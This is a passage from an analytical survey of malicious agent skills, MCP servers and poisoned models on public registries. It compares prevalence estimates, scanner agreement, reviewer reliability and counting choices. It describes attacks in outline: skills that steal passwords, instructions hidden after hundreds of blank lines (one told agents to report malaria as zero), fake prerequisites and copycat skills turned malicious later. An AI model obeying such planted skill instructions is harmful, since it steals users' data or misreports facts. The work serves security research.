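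A language model then compared each skill with the project's description and with parts of up to three other files. In about 72% of cases, the skill's subject matched the project's at least moderately well. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious.

The 0.52% is a share of cases that two scanners had flagged, so it can't be compared with Liu and colleagues' 0.16% of all skills. Applying it to all 8,153 flagged cases gives about 42 malicious skills, or roughly 0.02% of the 238,180 skills. Treating 0.52% as the malicious share of all skills would therefore overestimate this study's result by a factor of about 30. The 0.02% is a rough minimum because it assumes that no skill outside the 8,153 is malicious.

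The check also used a narrow definition of suspicious. In the 15 cases, the skill fits its project, but the project itself looks malicious and isn't a security tool. A harmful skill in a respectable-looking project would pass, and an attacker can write a respectable-looking description in a few minutes. Another 121 cases (4.2%) scored poorly because the skill had little to do with its project or the project was new and obscure. Some of those could be attacks too.

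Two researchers checked the method by hand on the 18 repositories still available from a random sample of 20, and judged all 18 benign. That result is compatible with a true malicious rate of up to about 15% among the flagged cases, so it can't confirm a figure as low as 0.52%. The sample probably included none of the 15 suspicious repositories, in which case no person had checked whether those were malicious. The study is good evidence that most scanner alerts on skills are false, but much weaker evidence of how many skills are malicious.

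### The outbreak on ClawHub

Leaving ClawHub out of the context check matters because ClawHub had the worst outbreak. The security firm Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry in early 2026 and found 341 malicious ones, or 11.9% (*ClawHavoc*, 2026). An OpenClaw bot helped the researcher Oren Yomtov with the work. Other evidence supports the scale of this finding. On 2 February, VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills detected within a few days. Wang and colleagues later recovered 597 publicly reported malicious skills from an archive of ClawHub's past uploads.

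Snyk's *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* reports a much lower figure for the same registry at almost the same time. Snyk scanned all 3,984 skills that ClawHub had hosted by 3 February. The scanner found at least one critical issue in 534 of them (13.4%), and researchers manually confirmed that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. They didn't have time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Koi's 341 falls between Snyk's two numbers, and the two firms may well have studied the same outbreak but had different amounts of time to check the skills.

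A few people can produce rates like these on a young registry. An attacker who has written one malicious skill can upload hundreds of versions under different names. Snyk found one party that had used a program to create more than 40 skills from the same pattern. When Wang and colleagues removed exact copies from their 597 samples, only 100 skills remained. If the same share of Koi's 341 skills were copies, fewer than 60 would be originals.

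Suppose a new registry has 2,500 honest skills and one attacker uploads 300 copies of a malicious one. The malicious share is then 300 in 2,800, or 10.7%. If the registry grows to 37,500 honest skills and the 300 copies remain, the share falls to 0.8%.

By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub, which then listed over 10,700 skills. The number of malicious skills found had more than doubled since Koi's first count, while their share had fallen from 11.9% to about 7.7%. Between the two counts, Koi found 483 more malicious skills and the registry gained about 7,850 listings. If all 483 were new, about 6% of the new listings were malicious, but some may have been older skills that Koi missed the first time. The campaign had also spread to every category on the site and included fake security scanners.

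### Seven registries and 150,108 skills

Wang and colleagues carried out the broadest count with a documented manual review. They collected skills from seven registries around March 2026 and kept 150,108 after removing duplicates. Their detector, MalSkills, lists the sensitive operations in all of a skill's files and traces how data moves between them. This lets it catch attacks split into steps that each look harmless, such as a skill whose instructions tell the agent to gather diagnostic files, whose settings file adds the user's cloud password to them, and whose script uploads everything.

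MalSkills flagged 620 skills. Two researchers reviewed each one, with a third to settle disagreements, and confirmed 400 as malicious, or 0.27% of the collection. The table gives each registry's rate before duplicates were removed.

| Registry | Skills collected | Flagged | Confirmed malicious | Share of skills collected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub | 37,858 | 252 | 230 | 0.61% |
| Skills.rest | 9,643 | 112 | 58 | 0.60% |
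| SkillsMP | 11,064 | 58 | 35 | 0.32% |
| Smithery | 10,598 | 39 | 20 | 0.19% |
| SkillsLLM | 30,734 | 51 | 25 | 0.08% |
| Skills Directory | 34,092 | 97 | 25 | 0.07% |
| Skills.sh | 30,789 | 11 | 7 | 0.02% |

ClawHub supplied more than half of the malicious skills, and without it the rate drops to 0.13%. ClawHub's own rate, 0.61%, is far below Koi's 11.9%. By then ClawHub was about 13 times larger, and many of the malicious skills reported earlier were gone. Wang and colleagues describe the 230 as previously undisclosed, so adding them to the 597 known samples gives at least 827 malicious uploads to ClawHub in its first few months.

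About a third of the flagged skills were false alarms. Many of these install software from the internet or log in to an outside service, and the reviewers often needed to see what a skill downloads to decide. The detector's misses are harder to count. It caught 92 of the 100 known ClawHub skills, but those used techniques that researchers already recognised. The eight it missed tended to rely on persuasion, such as documentation that sends the user to a harmful download, and new attacks of that sort would also be missing from the 400.

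Estimates of how common malicious skills are can depend heavily on which skills a study collects and how it examines them. Liu and colleagues put the malicious share of Skills.rest at 0.08% in January, and Wang and colleagues put it at 0.60% about two months later. Malicious skills may have become more common on the site, but the second study also covered fewer than half as many of its skills and used a different detector.

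The largest count comes from the antivirus company ESET. According to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026), ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and rated about 25,000 (2.8%) suspicious and more than 3,000 (0.33%) malicious. Palmer (2026), in *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools*, presented the findings as a big rise. The malicious share in the three large counts does rise, from 0.16% in January to 0.27% around March and 0.33% for the half-year. But each count used a different detector and mix of registries, so one careful rescan of the same skills would be better evidence of a trend than all three counts together.

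Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* gives a much higher figure for ClawHub. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, compared what each of 49,943 skills declares with what its code and instructions do. Four in five had at least one mismatch, and the team attributed 81% of the mismatches it classified to careless developers. It found that 2,490 skills (5.0%) combine several steps into what looks like an attack. One of the two most common combinations is reading a secret and sending it somewhere, which legitimate skills also do to log in to online services. Unit 42 calls the 2,490 skills candidates for review, and it didn't run the skills to see what they do. The 5.0% is therefore comparable to Liu and colleagues' 4.4% that matched a pattern, not to their 0.16%.

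### Counts from the second half of 2026

The newest figures are mostly totals, and their denominators are harder to determine. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) gave results for 35,878 skills that had reached the service. VirusTotal judged 6,637 of them (18.5%) malicious. People and registries have more reason to submit a skill that worries them, so this rate is probably higher than the rate among all skills.

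VirusTotal also defines "malicious" fairly broadly. The skills it labels malicious include one that only opens the computer's calculator and another whose hidden command is a placeholder that wouldn't work. Fourteen more are usable skills with a hidden comment that registers the agent with an outside service. Liu and colleagues might have confirmed some of these and rejected others.

The October figures are more useful for understanding detection. About 4,100 of the malicious skills (62%) contained no malicious code, only instructions in plain English, so a scanner that reads only scripts would miss them. Just 90 of the malicious skills (1.4%) hid their instructions, 56 of them by placing the harmful line after dozens or hundreds of blank ones. One skill that looked up health statistics instructed the agent, after 733 blank lines, to report malaria in Nigeria as zero.

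In November, *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported a count by the security company Acronis. If all 575 came from ClawHub, they would be 20% of the registry that Koi audited, but only 0.9% of the 67,453 skills in the later dataset by Koc and colleagues, who say they didn't build it to estimate prevalence.

In August, Zenity (2026), which sells security for AI agents, reported finding dozens of malicious skills in public registries. That would be a tiny share of hundreds of thousands of skills, but one of them had more than 250,000 installs and had reached the top 150 on one of the most popular registries, where it went unnoticed for several months. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes a related campaign on Skills.sh, in which a single family of skills had 1.7 million installs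 (not unique users).

Skills.sh had the lowest malicious share in Wang and colleagues' table, at seven of 30,789 skills. In February, Snyk had found no critical issue in any of the 100 most used skills on Skills.sh. The attackers in the August campaign copied popular skills under similar names, kept the copies harmless until they had gained installs, and then added instructions to steal passwords and keys. Both earlier scans could therefore have been right about the skills they covered. A low malicious share also gives little reassurance when one of the malicious skills is among the most popular.

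Attackers might not need to publish their own skills. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 listed skills whose GitHub repositories could be taken over because the original owners had changed their account names. The most popular had 2,032 downloads. None of the 121 would count as malicious, but anyone who claimed one of the old names could replace the skill's contents for everyone who installed it afterwards. The researchers registered the names themselves to prevent takeovers.

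### MCP servers and other plugins

These counts exclude MCP servers, another common way to extend an agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard that lets an agent call tools run by someone else, such as a calendar or a database. Liu and colleagues left MCP servers out because they work differently from skills. A skill's files run on the user's computer, where a researcher can collect and read them. An MCP server's code often runs on a machine its operator controls, so the operator can change what a tool does without publishing anything. A count of files in a registry would miss such a change, and the rates for skills can't be assumed to apply to MCP servers.

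Attacks can also combine skills and MCP servers. One of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, Lark Agent, came with a settings file that connected the user's agent to an MCP server in the attacker's workspace. Researchers counting malicious skills would catch this attack only if they read the settings file, and those counting malicious servers might find nothing wrong with the server.

Liu and colleagues cite a study by Xinyue Shen and colleagues of 755,297 custom GPTs, an older kind of plugin. Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks and shared in OpenAI's GPT Store. The study found that 2,051 of them, or 0.27%, broke the rules. Wang and colleagues' figure for skills is also 0.27%, but the match is a coincidence. The GPT count covers policy violations such as leaking private information and producing harmful content. Most of the 400 malicious skills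 stole data from the user's own machine, which custom GPTs can't do because they run on OpenAI's servers and have no direct access to the user's files.

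## How far do scanners and human reviewers agree?

Every count of confirmed malicious uploads depends on someone's judgement. Scanners for agent skills agree with one another only slightly more often than chance. Human reviewers agree far more, but mostly on small sets of skills that other tools have picked out. When a second team rechecked the best-documented of these sets, it confirmed only about three fifths of the skills as malicious.

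### Agreement beyond chance

When malicious uploads are rare, two scanners can agree almost all the time even if neither can detect them. If each flagged 1% of skills independently at random, they would still agree on about 98% of skills, because both would pass them.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

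Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

Koc and colleagues released a snapshot of ClawHub from 31 May 2026. ClawHub uses three scanners. VirusTotal checks a skill's files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. A static analyser searches code and text for risky patterns, such as exposed passwords. SkillSpector examines a skill's instructions and the permissions it asks for, partly with a language model. The table uses this snapshot to compare VirusTotal with the static analyser. A skill counts as flagged if the scanner rated it suspicious or malicious.

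| | Static analysis flagged it | Static analysis did not | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VirusTotal flagged it | 586 | 4,639 | 5,225 |
| VirusTotal did not | 3,848 | 58,380 | 62,228 |
| Total | 4,434 | 63,019 | 67,453 |

The two scanners gave the same answer on 58,966 skills, or 87.42%, but chance alone would produce 86.70% agreement. VirusTotal flagged 7.7% of all skills and static analysis flagged 6.6%, so if their flags were unrelated, both would flag about 0.5% of skills and both would pass about 86.2%. Kappa is therefore (0.8742 − 0.8670) ÷ (1 − 0.8670), or 0.054. The scanners flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 344 expected by chance.

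Kappa can't get very high when one scanner flags far more than the other. SkillSpector flagged 48.7% of the skills, so even if it had flagged every skill that VirusTotal flagged, kappa for that pair would have been only 0.16. The actual kappa was 0.045, and part of the shortfall comes from the difference in how often the two tools flag skills. Different flagging rates don't explain the low kappa between VirusTotal and static analysis, which flagged similar numbers of skills and could have reached a kappa above 0.9.

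### Do the scanners specialise, or are most flags noise?

Across the three pairs of scanners, kappa ranges from 0.045 to 0.082. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half the registry, but 81.9% of these were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. Agreement was also low on Skills.sh, where Holzbauer and colleagues found that all five of their scanners flagged only 33 of 27,111 skills.

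Koc and colleagues think the scanners disagree because they inspect different things. Their main evidence is how often each scanner flagged the skills given each registry verdict. A language model, nearly always GPT-5.5, assigns that verdict after receiving the three scanners' results and information about where the skill came from.

| Registry verdict | Skills | VirusTotal flagged | Static analysis flagged | SkillSpector flagged | No scanner flagged |
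| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 41,743 (61.9%) | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 (37.8%) | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 (0.3%) | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

On their reading, VirusTotal catches known malware in the files that come with a skill, while SkillSpector catches skills that request too much power or disclose too little. An antivirus engine isn't designed to flag a vague description, and a tool that analyzes instructions may miss an infected program. A registry that relied on one scanner would therefore miss problems that scanner doesn't check for.

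This is plausible, but the table supports it less well than it seems to. VirusTotal's result is one of the language model's inputs, so some of the 72.8% agreement is built in. The malicious row also covers only 150 of VirusTotal's 5,225 flags, and 1,847 of the others were on skills the registry rated clean. If SkillSpector simply ignored malware, it should have flagged malicious skills about as often as clean ones, but it flagged them much less often. One possible reason is that Koc and colleagues count a missing result as no flag, and 1,231 skills had no SkillSpector result. If ClawHub stopped some malicious skills before SkillSpector scanned them, they would appear in the table as skills SkillSpector had passed.

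Agreement between all three scanners isn't a sign of malice either. SkillSpector flagged only 14 of the 206 skills rated malicious, so at most 14 of the 468 skills that all three scanners flagged (3%) could have been rated malicious.

To check ClawHub's scanners, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *After the Party*, had two annotators with five and seven years of experience label 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. The annotators judged that 69 skills raised a definite concern that a person should review, which is a much lower bar than malice. The table gives the results, weighted to represent the 276 skills the sample came from.

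| Scanner | Precision | Recall | Specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ClawHub's language-model scanner | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Static analysis | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

These rates imply that about 39% of the 276 skills deserved a review, so picking skills at random would have given a precision of 39%. VirusTotal's 51% is only a modest improvement. The other two scanners did clearly better than chance, but human reviewers also thought that 24% of the skills no scanner had flagged deserved a review. Xiong and Zhang point out that a small overlap between scanners doesn't prove that they complement each other, because poor scanners would also overlap very little. Their sample was also unusual because it included only skills whose files hadn't changed between March and June.

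Many flags identify something real but harmless. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, tested six detectors on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills, then read 2,790 of the findings that had led detectors to block harmless skills. In 36% of these findings, the detector had flagged a skill for reading passwords, settings or other local data. One blocked skill, `clawcall`, makes phone calls for the user and was flagged for sending its access key to the company that had issued it. Another 19% of the findings were about code that an attacker might exploit, but an attacker could control the input in only 1% of those.

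Some of the disagreement between scanners comes from using different names for the same danger. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Skill or Threat?*, translated four scanners' reports on 386 skills into a common vocabulary and listed the dangers reported for each skill. About 80% of the items on this list came from only one scanner. But in a separate set of malicious skills, Cisco's scanner labelled a command a supply chain attack, while another scanner, Caterpillar, described the same command as running remote code. A tally of categories would count that as two dangers, each found by one scanner.

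The idea that the scanners specialise is a reasonable argument for showing users several reports, but it doesn't help much with counting malicious skills. At least one scanner flags 52.8% of skills, and all of them flag 0.69%. In both groups, most of the skills are ones the registry itself doesn't consider malicious.

### Two reviewers and 359 flags

Human reviewers also disagree. Two researchers working with Etteib and colleagues sorted 359 flagged skills. They agreed that 131 were malicious, 80 were dual-use tools and 27 were false alarms, but disagreed on the other 121. The precision of the flags depends on whether the dual-use and disputed cases count as malicious.

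| Dual-use tools | Disputed cases left out | Disputed cases harmless | Disputed cases malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 131 of 158 (83%) | 131 of 279 (47%) | 252 of 279 (90%) |
| Harmless | 131 of 238 (55%) | 131 of 359 (36%) | 252 of 359 (70%) |
| Malicious | 211 of 238 (89%) | 211 of 359 (59%) | 332 of 359 (92%) |

Etteib and colleagues report the 83% and the 89%, which both leave out the disputed cases. This may well skew the figures, because the disputed cases may split differently from the others. A skill that divides two experienced reviewers probably contains weaker evidence of malice than one they agree on. The middle row's range of 36% to 70% fits the study's own definition best.

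The study's published text has the symbol κ where the kappa value for the two reviewers should be. The reviewers agreed on 238 of 359 skills, or 66%. If their overall labels were distributed like the labels they agreed on, kappa would be roughly 0.4 to 0.5. That is much better agreement than there is among the scanners, though the reviewers still disagreed on about a third of the skills.

Adding a second detector helped to remove false alarms but not disputed cases. Etteib and colleagues compared their detector with a language model that read each skill in full. Both flagged 133 skills, of which only three were false alarms. Based on the study's other figures, 59 were malicious, so the remaining 71 were dual-use or disputed. The two detectors relied on the same language model for their final judgement, so both could easily have misclassified the same skill.

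### What the kappa of 0.89 was computed on

Liu and colleagues report that their two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills, with a kappa of 0.89. This is one of the highest figures in the literature, but it's unclear which skills it covers. In the main text, they give it for the 762 skills that had behaved suspiciously in a test run, but in an appendix they give it for the 157 skills they confirmed as malicious.

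The reported 94.5% agreement and kappa of 0.89 fit neither the set of 762 skills nor the set of 157. The reviewers disagreed on nine skills. Among 762, that would mean 98.8% agreement and a kappa of about 0.96. Among 157, it would mean 94.3% agreement, which is close to the reported figure, but nearly all of those verdicts would have been "malicious", so chance agreement would have been almost as high and kappa would have been about zero. Getting both reported figures requires a set in which about half of the verdicts were "malicious", and with nine disagreements that set would contain about 160 skills. Liu and colleagues may have computed kappa on a subset that they don't describe, or one of the numbers may be wrong.

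Even if the kappa of 0.89 were correct, it would be weak evidence of how well reviewers would agree across the whole registry, because they saw less than 1% of it. The table shows how two hypothetical reviewers would do on the 762 skills and on all 98,380, assuming that 157 are malicious in both cases. Both reviewers recognise every malicious skill, but each independently misjudges one harmless skill in a hundred.

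| | 762 skills after filtering | All 98,380 skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless skills that each reviewer calls malicious | 6 | 982 |
| Share of skills on which they agree | 98.4% | 98.0% |
| Kappa | 0.95 | 0.14 |

The reviewers are equally careful in both columns, but in the whole registry their mistakes outnumber the malicious skills six to one. The filtered set also has easier cases, since each skill in it had already done something suspicious while being recorded. The two reviewers had also written the patterns that selected the skills, so they probably started with a similar idea of what an attack looks like.

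### A second opinion on the same 157 skills

Yang and colleagues needed reliable labels for their test, so they reviewed all 157 skills again. They called a skill malicious if its author meant to harm the user, suspicious if the intent was unclear, and risky if the intent was legitimate but the skill could do damage. They confirmed 95 as malicious, judged 34 harmless, and labeled the other 28 suspicious or risky.

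The two teams define "malicious" in much the same way, so most of the difference must come from how they read the evidence. Counting 95 skills as malicious lowers Liu and colleagues' rate from 0.16% to 0.10%. Yang and colleagues may be wrong about some cases, because Liu and colleagues had recordings of what the skills did when they ran, and some of the harm may not be visible in the files.

The correction probably isn't spread evenly. Of the 157 skills, 85 came from one publisher that used a single template. If Yang and colleagues rated those 85 alike, they must have rated them all malicious, because their other categories together hold only 62 skills. That would leave just ten malicious skills among the 72 from everyone else. The reviewers may not have been that consistent, but the original count would still be much more certain for the publisher's skills than for the rest.

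They also rechecked a set of malicious skills collected from real registries for MalSkillBench, a benchmark for skill scanners. The set had 703 entries, but only 193 remained after they removed copies, and they confirmed 148 of those (77%) as malicious. So between a fifth and two fifths of the skills that researchers had labelled malicious were not confirmed in a second review.

Detectors do worst on these cases. All 34 harmless skills in the recheck of Liu and colleagues' set had once been labelled malicious, so they look like attacks. Yang and colleagues ran Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, with three language models. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.79 on this set with Qwen3.6 and 0.16 with DeepSeek-V4.

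### Antivirus labels depend on a threshold and a date

VirusTotal's engines can also disagree with each other about the same file. VirusTotal reports how many engines flag a file, and whoever uses the report has to decide how many are enough to call it malicious. Suppose a registry holds 67,453 harmless files and each of 70 engines wrongly flags one file in a thousand, independently of the others. About 4,560 files would count as malicious with a threshold of one engine, compared with about four with a threshold of three. Real engines don't make their mistakes independently, so the drop would be smaller in practice, but a threshold of one engine is still very sensitive.

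A high threshold misses malware that few engines recognise yet. *Maat* (2020), a study of Android apps, compared VirusTotal's results with labels that people had assigned by hand. For recent apps, requiring three or four engines to flag an app gave more accurate labels than requiring either one engine or half of them.

No threshold stays best for long, because the engines and their verdicts change. In *Maat*, the accuracy of fixed thresholds rose and fell within four months in 2019. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) followed the same apps and found one of the causes. Between late September and early November 2019, VirusTotal dropped some engines from its reports on two malicious apps, although those engines had labeled the apps correctly. VirusTotal also didn't rescan old files automatically, so a dataset could mix new and outdated results.

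These studies are old and cover phone apps, but ClawHub's figures have similar problems. In the June data that Xiong and Zhang used, VirusTotal's results included 210 skills marked malicious and 4,643 marked suspicious. The malicious skills alone make up 0.3% of the skills with a result, and the two groups together make up 7.7%.

The reported share of ClawHub skills that VirusTotal flagged also fell quickly. In Holzbauer and colleagues' data from around March 2026, 4,421 of 12,213 skills (36.2%) failed VirusTotal's check. At the end of May, VirusTotal had flagged 5,225 of the 65,640 skills for which Koc and colleagues had results (8.0%). If all the flagged skills from March were still listed and still flagged, VirusTotal would have flagged only 1.5% of the newer ones. It's more likely that ClawHub removed many flagged skills, that VirusTotal's verdicts on others changed, or that the two studies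 recorded failed checks differently.

### Circular validation

A scanner's results can look confirmed when the supporting evidence comes from the scanner itself or a similar tool. This mistake is easy to make with language models. SkillSpector uses one, and another produces ClawHub's final verdict after seeing SkillSpector's report. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that the two may agree because they work in similar ways, so they studied how often the scanners disagree, which a shared method can't exaggerate, rather than how often they match the verdict.

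*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared language models' judgements with people's on a related task, finding rule violations in records of what AI agents had done. Measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, agreement with people was 0.42 for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 and 0.50 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, while repeated runs of the same model agreed with each other at 0.74. A repeated verdict from one model is therefore mostly evidence that the model is consistent. Agreement between the two models was more useful, because people's judgements matched the models' more often in those cases.

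The labels used to test scanners can come from language models too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a benchmark of agent skills in which people supplied the reference scores for only 15 of the 54 groups of test cases. A model that the researchers had tuned to match those human scores supplied the other 39. They admit that their paper argues against this arrangement and that they would have had no benchmark without it.

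An evaluation can be circular even without a language model. Liu and colleagues report that their method has a precision of 99.6%, based on a test with 150 malicious and 150 harmless skills. They drew the malicious ones from the 157 that the method had already confirmed, and the harmless ones from the 94,093 skills that had matched none of its patterns. They also replaced 12 harmless skills that the two reviewers disagreed about. The test therefore left out the cases most likely to cause mistakes, such as the 605 skills that had behaved suspiciously but that the reviewers had cleared. Yang and colleagues did a more independent test by rechecking the 157 confirmed skills, and they judged 34 harmless. By their labels, at least a fifth of the confirmed skills were mistakes.

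Takedowns are the other common form of confirmation. Liu and colleagues argue that the removal of all 157 skills validates their labels, because the registries' maintainers could also see user reports and download records. But maintainers who remove whatever researchers report would also have removed all 157. If Yang and colleagues' recheck is right, 34 of the removed skills were harmless.

A maintainer's decision to remove an upload is better evidence that it was malicious if the maintainer also rejects some reports. npm removed only 19 of the 41 packages that Duan and colleagues reported to it, so each removal is some evidence that the package was malicious. Researchers could test whether a registry's reviewers reject mistaken reports by arranging with the registry to include a few skills known to be harmless, without telling the reviewers. If the reviewers removed those skills too, their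 other removals would not confirm that the reported skills were malicious.

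## Which unit and which denominator should be used?

Published rates could differ widely even if every reviewer agreed on which uploads are malicious, because researchers choose what to count and what to divide it by. Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face found so few malicious models that they are easy to count in several ways.

| Unit | Count |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious repositories on Hugging Face | 5 |
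| The same, plus a copy on Ollama | 6 |
| Different model files | 3 |
| Accounts | 2 |
| All repositories those accounts created, including empty ones | 17 |
| Downloads by 27 November 2026 | 2,428 |
| Downloads by 28 November 2026 | 2,807 |

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) notes that timdedid's three models are byte-identical, so there are only three different files. KIberblick matched the copy on Ollama to one of the malicious files by its hash, a fingerprint of the file's contents. Faisal gives the later download figure.

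Versions are harder to count. Mir2k replaced the templates in both of its models twice on 26 November, so each repository has at least three versions. All of them contain the hidden program, but only the last two in each repository make the model urge the user to run it. The two repositories hold either six or four malicious versions, depending on whether the hidden program alone makes a version malicious.

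The numerator and denominator also have to match. Protect AI's 3.7% divides flagged models by repositories, which is fair because a repository normally holds one model. Dividing its 352,000 issues by repositories would give 25%, and dividing flagged models by versions would give 1.2%.

### Rolling up from skills to repositories

On Skills.sh, Holzbauer and colleagues found that at least one scanner had flagged 12,004 of 62,219 skills (19.29%). When they counted a repository as flagged if it contained any flagged skill, the share was 3,878 of 8,451 repositories (45.89%).

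The rate rises because a repository with many skills has many chances to trigger a scanner. If a scanner flags each skill with probability p, independently of the others, it passes all n skills in a repository with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one flag is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a scanner wrongly flags 5% of harmless skills, a repository with ten harmless skills has a 1 − 0.95^10 = 40% chance of being counted as malicious. The table gives the chance for other sizes.

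| Harmless skills in the repository | Scanner wrongly flags 1% of skills | Scanner wrongly flags 5% of skills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1% | 5% |
| 5 | 4.9% | 22.6% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 40.1% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 92.3% |

Repositories on Skills.sh averaged 7.4 skills each. At a flag rate of 19.29%, a repository of that size would have a 79% chance of containing at least one flagged skill if flags were independent. The actual share of repositories with a flagged skill was 45.89%. Part of the gap probably comes from a few very large repositories that raise the average. Flags also aren't independent, since an author who writes one skill that downloads software will often write others that do.

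Counting flagged repositories instead of flagged skills can make popular skills look more dangerous than average rather than safer. Scanners flagged 16.16% of the skills with more than 1,000 installs, which is below the site's average, but 61.40% of the repositories behind highly installed skills, which is far above it. The repository figure is probably so high because a flag on an obscure skill also counts against the popular skills in the same repository.

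The same thing can happen with files, because Hugging Face shows a warning on the whole repository if one file is unsafe. It can also happen with scanners. The 19.29% figure includes every skill that any scanner flagged, while the strictest of the site's own scanners flagged only 13.8%. Adding a scanner can raise the combined figure but can't lower it.

Rolling results up from skills to repositories makes more sense once someone has confirmed that a skill is malicious, because there is then good reason to distrust its author and so everything else in the repository. A false alarm on one skill is no reason to distrust the others.

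### Copies

Many skills are available from several places. Holzbauer and colleagues retrieved 296,389 skills from three registries and GitHub, and removing duplicates by hash left 238,180, about a fifth fewer. All 16,755 skills from ClawHub remained, but only 67% of the 136,095 from GitHub did, apparently because the researchers processed ClawHub first. Malicious rates calculated for each source after deduplication would therefore depend partly on the processing order.

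Deduplicating by hash removes only exact copies. In Liu and colleagues' study, one publisher's 85 templated skills each name a different brand, so all 85 would remain. Deduplication can therefore raise the malicious share by removing republished benign skills while keeping an attacker's variations.

The opposite error is to remove copies only from the malicious skills. Yang and colleagues removed copies from one set of 703 malicious skills, which left 193. Dividing 193 instead of 703 by a registry's full listing, copies included, would make the rate 3.6 times lower.

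A study of user risk should keep copies, because each one is another listing that a user might pick, but a study of attack techniques should remove both copies and near-copies.

### Many uploads from a few attackers

One publisher accounted for 85 (54.1%) of the 157 skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious. The concentration was even greater among 703 malicious ClawHub skills that *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) collected from 50 accounts. Two of the accounts had published 569 of the skills (81%). In total, 607 of the skills (86%) used the same trick of telling the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite.

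Some of that concentration comes from how Guo, Jia and colleagues searched. They started with skills that others had reported and then looked for more by the same accounts, which favours prolific publishers. But ClawHub clearly had large campaigns. They cite the security company Antiy, which reported a single campaign with 1,184 malicious skills.

Skills from one template tell a researcher little more than one of them would. Statisticians express this as an *effective sample size*, the number of independent observations that would give equally precise results. If all the skills from one publisher are alike, it is:

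(total number of skills)² ÷ (sum of the squares of each publisher's number of skills)

If the other 72 skills in Liu and colleagues' set each came from a different publisher, the effective sample size is 157² ÷ (85² + 72), or about 3.4. For Guo, Jia and colleagues' 703 skills, it is at most about three. These are worst cases because they assume that skills from one publisher are completely alike, but the true effective sample sizes are still far below 157 and 703.

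In Liu and colleagues' results, the one large publisher makes the combination of credential harvesting and remote script execution look typical of malicious skills. The two occur together in 88 of the 157 malicious skills (56%), but 83 of those 88 came from that publisher. Among other publishers' malicious skills, the combination occurs in five of 72 (7%). Liu and colleagues warn that their totals partly reflect one campaign.

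Clustering also makes the malicious share less certain. If 157 independent attackers had each uploaded one skill, the usual 95% interval around the 0.16% rate would run from about 0.14% to 0.19%. But the rate would have been 0.07% if the large publisher had chosen another site, and 0.25% if a second publisher of the same size had joined it. Liu and colleagues collected nearly everything the two registries listed, so this uncertainty is about the rate in another month or on another registry.

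Counting repositories gives a steadier rate than counting skills. Liu and colleagues' skills came from 11,246 repositories. Guo, Jia and colleagues describe the big publisher's skills as a single upload, so at most 73 of the repositories were malicious, or 0.65%. Leaving out that publisher barely changes the repository rate but cuts the skill rate by more than half.

Tests of scanners have the same weakness. VirusTotal flagged 87.9% of Guo, Jia and colleagues' 703 skills, but only 21.6% of their full benchmark, which consists mostly of skills they generated to cover many kinds of attack. Of the 703 skills, 609 deliver malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of those but only about 13 of the other 94. The 87.9% therefore mainly reflects how well VirusTotal detects those few campaigns, and is a poor guide to how it would do against other attacks.

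Counting campaigns instead of uploads avoids these problems but requires more judgement. Liu and colleagues linked skills from three publishers because the skills used the same packages and infrastructure. An attacker who used separate infrastructure for each account would look like several attackers, so the number of accounts is usually an upper limit on the number of people behind them.

### Choosing the denominator

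Zhao and colleagues found 91 malicious models among 705,991 repositories, 133,058 of which were empty. The table shows how their rates and Düzgün's change with the denominator.

| Malicious finding | Denominator | Size | Rate per million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 91 models | All models analysed | 705,991 | 129 |
| 91 models | Models that aren't empty | 572,933 | 159 |
| 76 pickle models | Models in pickle formats | 362,589 | 210 |
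| 15 Keras models | Models in Keras formats | 17,739 | 846 |
| 9 dataset scripts | All datasets | 176,386 | 51 |
| 9 dataset scripts | Datasets with a loading script | 6,578 | 1,368 |
| 5 GGUF models | All public model repositories | 3,273,389 | 1.5 |
| 5 GGUF models | Repositories with GGUF files | 226,310 | 22 |

Datasets look safer than models when the denominator is everything on the site, with 51 malicious uploads per million compared with 129. But only 3.7% of datasets had a script that could run code, and among those the rate was 1,368 per million, more than six times the rate for pickle models. Both comparisons are correct, but the higher dataset rate is the relevant one for someone about to run a dataset's script, while the 51 applies to a dataset picked at random.

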